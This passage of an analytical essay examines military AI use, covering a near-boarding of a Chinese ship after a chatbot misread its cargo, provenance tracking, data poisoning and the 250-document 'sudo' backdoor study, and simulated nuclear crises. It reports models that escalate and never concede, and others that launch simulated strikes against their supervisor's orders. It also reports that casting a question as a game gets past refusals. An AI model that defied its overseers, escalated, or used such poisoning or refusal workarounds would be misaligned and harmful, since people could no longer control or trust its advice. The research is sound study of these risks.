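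The tool is also unidentified. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, only as a possibility. Accounts differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express writes that the analyst supplied it, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes a system that drew on government databases. If the system retrieved the documents itself, the analyst may never have read them.

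One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is an opinion about how China would have responded, and a boarding might instead have ended in a fruitless search and a diplomatic protest. The risk was still serious, because China was not involved in the war and Washington did not announce a channel with Beijing for AI incidents until September.

### What the second use of AI removed

A chatbot's answer is easy to recognise because it appears below the user's question, has a conversational tone, and often carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. An officer who received the claim in that form would have known to ask where it came from. But the second use of AI put the claim into a format that, as Ynet points out, military decision-makers are used to trusting.

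This trust used to have some basis, because writing a proper report took effort and training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all reports were carefully checked, and that 90 per cent of those had a polished standard format, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The format then had a likelihood ratio of 3, and a reader who saw it could be 75 per cent confident that the report had been carefully checked. When software can put any text into the format, the ratio falls to 1 and the reader's confidence should fall to 50 per cent. Readers who learned their habits before the software arrived will still feel 75 per cent confident.

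A standard format can also help if it makes analysts state their sources and doubts. However, a language model can write a plausible entry in the sources field whether or not it is accurate, so the field is useful only if someone checks it against the documents.

### Where the analytic standards should have helped

The United States already had standards for this kind of work. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, consider alternative explanations, and keep what sources reported separate from their own assumptions and judgments. The standards grew out of a 2004 law that Congress passed after intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

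| Step | Check that the standards or ordinary caution would call for | What the accounts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst queries the chatbot | Judge how reliable the manifest intelligence is | Unknown |
| The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | Compare the answer with the documents and consider other cargoes | Missing or failed, since the error survived |
| AI formats the report | State the method, the uncertainty and which claims are inferences | Apparently failed, since officials discovered the chatbot's role only later |
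| The report circulates | Have a second analyst review it before release | Unknown |
| Staff plan the boarding | Examine the underlying intelligence before acting | Done late, with aircraft already in the air |

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. A reviewer may have approved it, or no one may have reviewed it.

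It is also uncertain whether the directive formally applied, because it governs analysis by the intelligence agencies, and a military command may use its own version. Reports that only pass on raw information follow different rules. If the analyst used that format, readers would have taken the chatbot's inference for something a source had reported.

Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information. A new rule might help, but Directive 203 already calls for a description of methods, which would include saying that a chatbot inferred the claim from a manifest. The more important gap may be that nothing stopped a report without that description from circulating.

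The timing of the last check is easier to defend. Crews can turn aircraft back, while a boarding is much harder to undo, so sending aircraft up on a doubtful report may make sense for the same reason that SAC started its bombers' engines in 1980. The military should worry that, in the published accounts, the check appears to have depended on officials choosing to take a closer look.

The ship left more time for checking than a missile in flight would. A cargo ship moving at 15 knots covers only 15 nautical miles in the hour it might take to reread the sources. Some of the pressure to act quickly came from inside the organisation. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials said that AI was pushing analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.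 This fits the argument about tempo, although nobody has shown that haste caused this particular error.

### Provenance, claim by claim

A list of references at the end of a report would not have solved the problem, because a reader could not tell which sentence came from which document. Provenance tracking attaches a record to each claim. Here is how it might look for an imaginary ship:

| Claim | What it rests on | Kind of claim | Who checked it |
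|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cargo includes 40 crates of aluminium tubes | Manifest, page 3 | Source text | An analyst, against the original |
| 2. The buyer has also ordered vacuum pumps | An intercepted call | Machine translation | Nobody |
| 3. The tubes are parts for uranium centrifuges | Claims 1 and 2 | Machine inference | Nobody |
| 4. The ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme | Claim 3 | Machine rewording | Nobody |

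The full record would also include each source's date, the AI tool's name and version, and the exact question the analyst asked. In the report itself, claim 4 would carry a visible label such as "machine inference, unchecked", and the label would have to stay attached when someone copied the sentence into a briefing.

Rewording a claim must never improve its status. Claim 4 sounds more official than claim 3 but adds no evidence, so it remains an unchecked inference until a person has examined the underlying sources.

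Planning software could then use the record to limit what staff do with the report. It would let them collect more intelligence or ready aircraft on the basis of claim 4, but it would block a boarding order until a named analyst had opened the manifest and the intercept and confirmed that they supported claim 3. In an emergency, a commander could override the block by giving their name and a written reason. If each of the four claims took 15 minutes to check, the delay would be an hour. That is acceptable for a cargo ship but too long for an incoming missile, so in that case staff would have to decide in advance which sources to trust.

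Even with such a record, an analyst under pressure can confirm a claim without reading anything, much as the army targeter using Maven clicked "accept" on one target after another. Provenance also shows where a claim came from but not whether it is true, so a forged manifest could have a flawless record.

### How one source becomes three

Suppose the imaginary report reaches a regional headquarters, whose staff include it in their daily summary. Another command's AI tool finds the summary and uses it in a threat assessment. An officer now has a report, a summary and an assessment, each from a different organisation, that all identify nuclear components on the ship but depend on the same chatbot answer.

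Mistaking repeated reports for independent ones can greatly affect the officer's judgment. Suppose the odds that the ship carries such components are 1 to 50 before any report, and a report is four times as likely if it does than if it doesn't. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving a probability of about 56 per cent. If the second and third only repeat the first, the odds rise by a factor of 4 and the probability is about 7 per cent. The Cold War command posts faced the same problem when one computer fed several screens, but an officer can more easily learn which screens share a computer than which paragraphs share a source.

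Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical version in which the original event is fictional. One AI assistant summarises a missile strike from a military exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response, but the exercise label is lost along the way. The article recommends keeping information about a report's origin attached through each handoff and running trials in which testers deliberately insert errors. With a complete record, software could trace every report to its origins and show the officer that three documents have one source.

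Many news outlets reported the ship incident, but they relayed CNN's account and so do not independently confirm it. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* gives Iran as the supposed destination of the components, whereas NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound.

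### When an opponent plants the data

CNN's sources described a mistake, but an opponent could try to cause a similar one. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the incident to illustrate the danger of mixing military and open-source data. More data makes an AI-DSS more useful but also gives an opponent more places to interfere. An attacker who cannot get into a classified database can still publish a false shipping record, and a tool that combines that record with real intercepts may produce a classified report that few people are allowed to check.

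Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish between data poisoning, which corrupts the data that developers train a model on, and misleading inputs that reach the system during operations. A forged manifest would be a misleading input. Forging one is simpler than poisoning data because the attacker needs no access to the model and can write the forgery for one ship in one week.

Poisoning training data may also take less effort than the size of the dataset suggests. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden weakness in a language model of any size. In the experiments, the trigger word "sudo" made the model produce gibberish. An intelligence officer would notice gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 documents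 could produce a believable false claim about a ship's cargo. Researchers also found popular chatbots citing websites linked to Pravda, a pro-Russian propaganda network, which is closer to the ship case.

Searching more data also makes accidental matches more likely. If one harmless document in 100,000 looks like evidence of nuclear trade, a search of a million documents will turn up about ten such documents. An opponent who wants to cause a false alarm may only need to add one document that makes an existing coincidence look convincing.

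An attacker who plants false cargo data to waste American patrol time could cause inadvertent escalation by setting off a boarding and a clash with China. The victim may also notice the poisoning too late. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* contrasts data poisoning with traditional sabotage, which usually has immediate, visible effects. A poisoned database may keep producing normal-looking reports for months.

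The United States could carry out such an operation or be the target of one. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses both covert American efforts to make adversaries' AI less reliable and the need to defend against the same methods. But if US operators caused Chinese software to misread the movements of American ships, they might create the kind of false alarm that US forces experienced in the spring. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) finds little research on how disrupting military AI could threaten strategic stability.

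Provenance tracking gives only partial protection here. It would expose a hundred reports that repeat one web page, but an attacker could publish a hundred separate pages under different names. Someone still has to judge whether the original sources are genuine and independent. For an act as serious as a boarding, at least one of those sources should be hard for the opponent to forge.

### Would an unaided analyst have done better?

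Analysts made such mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. In the Minab case, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* names an analyst's missed note as one of the two central failures. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, although its speed and opacity leave more room for human error and misperception.

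The reply is fair, and one near miss cannot refute it. CNN's sources mentioned similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence community, but the number of errors is hard to interpret without the number of reports. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. At that scale, even a very reliable tool would produce some serious mistakes.

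What matters for escalation is how many false reports survive long enough for someone to act on them:

uncaught false reports = reports written × share that are false × share of false reports that reviewers miss

Suppose unaided analysts write 1,000 reports, 2 per cent are false, and reviewers miss a fifth of the false ones, so four get through. With AI, the analysts write 3,000 reports and only 1 per cent are false, but the same reviewers are overstretched and miss half of the false ones. Fifteen now get through, even though each report the analysts write is more likely to be true.

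A fair comparison could use past cases in which inspectors later established what a ship was carrying. Researchers would give analysts the original evidence and randomly assign them to work without AI, with a chatbot, or with a chatbot and provenance tracking. Some files would contain forged documents. Reviewers would decide which reports were fit to support a boarding, without knowing how the analysts had produced them. Researchers should count missed weapons shipments as well as false alarms, since a group that never reported anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

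The study would need about 1,140 assessments in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false reports from 2 to 4 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more if each analyst handled several cases. The military could supplement the experiment with its own reports, but only if it recorded which of them AI had helped to write.

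## Language models in simulated crises

Military staff can ask a language model what to do in a crisis, and it may recommend a threat or an attack. Researchers study this kind of advice by giving models a fictional crisis and recording what they choose. Because no people make decisions in these simulations, the results can show a model's tendencies but not how an official would respond to its advice.

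### The first studies, in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations of a 14-day crisis: GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries. Every day, each country chose from a list of 27 actions, and a language model then described the consequences.

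Elbaum and Panter (2025), who later reused this design, report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that every model escalated early on, even when the crisis began without an invasion or a cyberattack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. Nuclear attacks were also rare, but the jumps to violence were sudden and hard to predict.

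GPT-4-Base, the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated the most. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more of the answers people prefer. The result suggests that RLHF makes models less likely to escalate, but the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it.

A model that escalates might only be doing what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams of advisers. The 21 possible actions included no nuclear options.

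GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions at rates that were not significantly different from the experts'. The newer GPT-4 did so for only 10, and GPT-4o for 9. However, this count weights gathering intelligence the same as opening fire, and GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three models to fire at Chinese vessels. The simulated advisers also agreed with one another too easily, in what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony". Even making them all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect on the results.

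The researchers also tested leaving out the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities. The model may have given most weight to protecting service members, so an instruction to avoid escalation does not guarantee restraint when other goals compete with it.

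### A nuclear crisis between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

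The models chose from 30 actions. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores that Payne used to rank them:

| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals and threats, including moving tactical weapons forward (175) |
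| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threatening cities, then a final warning |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

In general, the side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. To simulate accidents, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing any action at 125 or above with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

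### What changed under a deadline

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns at the latest, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in these games:

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
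| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2's highest action in each game had a median score of 175, which represents moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. Under deadlines, the median rose to 900, which represents threatening cities. The scores only rank the actions, so this does not mean that the model escalated five times as much.

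GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 per cent in open-ended games to 75 per cent in games with a deadline, but it played only 12 games in total. If its six wins had fallen among those games at random, all six would have been in deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. Easier opponents may explain part of the rise, because GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the strongest player in open-ended games, in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games. They cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline.

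A more serious problem is that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. Payne acknowledges that, because he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. In one deadline scenario, the briefing warned that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, defeat meant the end of the government. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power, where losing was damaging but did not threaten immediate destruction.

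The fairest comparison is probably the scenario in which the two countries competed for mining rights that expired after 15 turns, because national survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2's peaks were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in open-ended games. This supports the view that the deadline had an effect, but the evidence comes from only two games. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. That would be the right comparison, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include this scenario.

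The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to produce an answer. The results therefore say little about tempo. They may instead reflect the fact that nobody can retaliate after the last turn. Let *g* be what a side gains by escalating now, *r* the cost of retaliation, and *q* the chance that there will be another turn in which the opponent can retaliate. Escalating makes sense when

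*g* > *q* × *r*

Suppose the gain from escalating, *g*, is 2 and the loss from retaliation, *r*, is 5. Early in the game, the chance that the opponent can still retaliate, *q*, is close to 1, so the expected loss is almost 5 and outweighs the gain. On the last turn, *q* is 0, so the expected loss is also 0. GPT-5.2 produced a similar explanation for one nuclear strike, writing that there was "no future turn to recover". Real crises rarely have a known last turn, and an opponent can retaliate after a negotiating deadline has passed.

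This explanation does not fit every game, because half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of a first-strike game, long before the deadline. The warning of an imminent attack seems a more likely cause of that attack.

The deadline games also show how forecasts can fail. In one, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened to go further than it did. GPT-5.2 instead used nuclear weapons on that turn. A tool that predicts a government's behaviour from years of calm could make the same mistake when the government believes it is running out of time.

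### Accidents and concessions

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice without choosing it. It had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725) in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out attack. GPT-5.2 did hold back at the last step, but this gave little protection because it had already escalated so far that a single accident could lead to all-out war.

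Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent when an action had been unintended, but none did. Models treated the opponent's accidents as deliberate aggression without considering other explanations, even though they had accidents themselves and were not short of time. An adviser that leaves out the possibility of an accident could contribute to inadvertent escalation.

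No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder to choose than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's design only partly explains this result. It rewarded the more forceful side with territory, and several briefings warned that backing down would encourage other rivals. But the smallest concession scored only five points below returning to the original positions, so choosing it should have lost almost no extra territory. The finding is a good reason to check whether a planning tool ever proposes a concession, especially if its instructions define success as holding ground.

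### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's games produced long records of a few crises, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) consists of many short questions. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI published it in August 2026. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

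The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They collected about 380,000 responses by giving each prompt five times to each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear option in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of responses, almost always a threat. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 2 per cent of responses.

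These figures seem far lower than Payne's, since at least one side made nuclear signals or threats in every one of his games. But a game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, which makes about 31 decisions for the two sides. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, 96 per cent of games would contain at least one:

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96

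Decisions in a game depend on one another, so this shows only that the two results can be compatible. A model that seems cautious when it answers one question may still threaten to use nuclear weapons during a long crisis.

Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That figure may be too high, because he counts any action at 450 or above on his scale as nuclear use, and the scale ranks threats against cities above strikes on military targets. A game in which the models only made threats could therefore count as one with nuclear use.

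The form of the test may also affect how forcefully a model acts. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated at least as far as threatening cities in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the benchmark's escalation scenarios. They could differ because Sonnet 4.5 is a newer version, or because models answered a single question in the benchmark but played to win in Payne's study.

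Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model, and it rejected arms control in 69 per cent of responses.

### The country, the wording and the language

The models' recommendations varied widely with the country making the decision. Averaged across models, 31 per cent of recommendations for North Korea were nuclear, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since governments have different nuclear policies. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the responses for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But if a staff used such a model to play the opponent in an exercise,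 the country's name alone could make nuclear threats seem more likely.

Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and suggested a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They raised the share of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. For the other five models, the change was not statistically significant. The rest of the text stayed the same, unlike in Payne's scenarios, so this result is better evidence that a more alarming description can itself make a model more forceful.

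The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same nuclear game in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues wrote all their own prompts in English.

Touchent also found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was a move in an academic game. A staff might accidentally get past a refusal by describing its question as an exercise. But the game made a strike attractive, because only one side had nuclear weapons and using them won the game.

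### What a staff misses when it asks once

The same model often gave different answers when a prompt was repeated. Across all eight models, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options |
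|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

The researchers listed the options in a new random order each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also used a setting that leaves a fair amount of randomness in the answers. Both choices make sense in a test, because a recommendation about nuclear weapons should not depend on which option is listed first.

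A staff that asks a model a question only once cannot see how much its answers vary. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs on a given question. If two headquarters each ask that question once, there is a 32 per cent chance that only one will receive that recommendation (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Each may assume that the model would give the same answer every time. Officers could then look for differences in their intelligence to explain a disagreement that arose by chance.

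Asking a model the same question several times helps, but a few runs are not enough to find rare answers. If a model gives a particular recommendation in 10 per cent of runs, five runs will miss it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). It takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

An officer who wants support for a nuclear threat can also keep asking until the model recommends one, which would take five attempts on average in the first example. If leaders see only the last answer, they will not know that the model advised against a threat in earlier runs. The staff would have to report every run to prevent this.

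Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right. Five runs of one model share the same training and briefing, so they are no more independent than NORAD's screens were in 1979. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Human advisers disagree too, but Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the benchmark cannot show whether models are less consistent than a group of officers. Still, an official who hears one officer's opinion knows that another might disagree, and may not expect the same of a single piece of software.

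The fixed list of options also limits the results. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. They often combined listed options or attached conditions, for example recommending diplomacy backed by pressure. A real staff could ask for such a plan, so the benchmark may make models look more rigid than they would be in use.

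### Are these games forecasts?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error". Wargames exist to study human judgment under pressure, and much of their value comes from players explaining their reasons afterwards. Researchers can learn about models by having them play each other, but they cannot use the results to predict how human leaders would act in a nuclear crisis.

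Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, most of which is about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. Little has been published on how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be sure how much each of these influences affects a model.

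Payne's position is closer to theirs than the headlines about his study suggest. He presents the games as a way to learn where models reason like people and where they don't, and says the models need to be checked against human behaviour before anyone uses them to study strategy. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), he writes that nobody is giving a chatbot the nuclear codes, but that models' behaviour matters as they begin to support human strategists.

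This is the stronger argument for decision support, because a government choosing an AI-DSS needs to know what the model tends to recommend. Governments should not rely on games between models to predict whether a rival will escalate. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training data, the model's recommendations are a greater concern, because a model trained mainly on public threats may also overestimate how willing an opponent is to carry them out.

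Payne also considered whether the Cold War setting had led the models to escalate. He points out that they behaved differently from one another when given the same briefings, and that each kept its style when it switched countries. The setting therefore did not fully determine their behavior, but it may still have made all three models more aggressive.

The role of RLHF is also uncertain. Payne argues that RLHF made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that the model abandoned this restraint when it faced certain defeat. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as nearly the reverse, that RLHF produces escalation. The high escalation of GPT-4-Base in 2024 fits Payne's view, but he could not test it without access to OpenAI's training process.

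All of these results also age quickly because developers have replaced many of the models tested, including the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 generation and several from the 2026 studies. Payne found similarities between his models' styles and those of earlier versions in a previous experiment with simpler games, but a staff still cannot assume that an update will leave a model's advice on escalation unchanged.

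### Can users make a model less escalatory?

Elbaum and Panter tested two methods that need no technical training. They used the design by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. All their simulations began without an invasion or cyberattack.

One method was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model gives each possible next word a score *s* and turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature *T*, the probability of word *i* is

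*P*(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

A low *T* gives the differences between scores more effect, so the model picks the highest-scoring word more often. The other method was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. One version summarised research on escalation. Another told the model to write down how it would balance its goals against the risk of provoking others, and a third told it to list ways to de-escalate.

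| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Write down how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The summary of research made little difference, so giving a model relevant knowledge may do less than telling it to apply that knowledge. With the de-escalation instruction, the total number of nuclear attacks across ten runs fell from about six to none. But ten runs with eight countries each give only 80 chances to observe an attack. Even if these were independent, seeing no attacks would be compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent.

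Lowering the temperature makes rare escalations less likely but common ones more likely, a weakness that these averages don't show. In a simplified case, a model chooses directly between restraint and attack. If restraint scores 2 and attack scores 0, the chance of an attack is 12 per cent at temperature 1 and 2 per cent at 0.5. If the scores are reversed, the chance rises from 88 to 98 per cent. A lower temperature would also make a model's answers more consistent without improving them.

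Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They consider their small model a hard test because it had less safety training than the models most people use. But a model that escalates easily has more room to improve, so larger models might benefit less. Fujimoto and Benz cite a study of 12 more recent models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Adding an instruction may not prevent this.

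It is also unclear whether these methods would improve advice to a person. The simulation measured how much countries escalated but not whether they achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. The US Navy faced the same problem after the Stark and the Vincennes. A better test would include crises in which a firm response prevents a war, so that a model could fail by doing too little as well as too much.

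An official who receives a recommendation for restraint would also need to know whether someone had instructed the tool to favour restraint. Otherwise the recommendation would look like a neutral judgment of the evidence. A leader may have good reasons to order such a preference, but a staff officer who adds it without telling anyone has made part of the political decision. Another officer could just as easily add 50 words that favour attack.

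## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

If a language model recommends making a threat during a crisis, the effect depends on how the official who reads the recommendation responds. The official may follow bad advice out of automation bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment, even when they have good reason to think the machine is more reliable.

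Both automation bias and algorithm aversion can kill. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to faulty automated identification and partly to a practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's identification of a civilian airliner. The navy's investigation does not support this account. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the captain's adviser never looked at the altitude it correctly displayed. Failing to read a machine's output differs from distrusting it and may need a different remedy.

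### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees some advice and can then change the answer. The researchers know the correct answer and decide whether the advice will be right, so there are four possible outcomes when the advice contradicts the first answer:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches | Correct use | Automation bias |
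| Person keeps the first answer | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Switching is often sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability *a*, a tool is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the tool is right is

*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

If the person is right 53 per cent of the time and the tool 90 per cent, the tool is right in 89 per cent of their disagreements, and the person should switch. If both are right 90 per cent of the time, the tool is right in only half of their disagreements. A high rate of switching is therefore evidence of bias only if people had good reason to doubt the advice.

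This method does not measure errors of omission, in which a tool raises no alert and its user does nothing. Anonymous officials allege that Pentagon staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence about the school in Minab. If that is true, the staff made this kind of error.

### Nine thousand adults and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, with some features obscured. In most trials they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively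 tested or still in testing.

People who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20 per cent for people with the least, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident that they understand the technology. If so, a short introductory course might make officers rely on AI more, although the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test training.

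People who identified every practice aircraft correctly later switched to the AI's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Much of the switching may therefore have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer, so the survey is better evidence about reliance in general than about automation bias.

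### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
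| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row gives the more useful comparison, because people can show automation bias only when the advice is wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4 to 12 per cent for cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the public, so they do not overlap.

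Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated. The evidence supports this only for cases where the advice was wrong, since the two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often.

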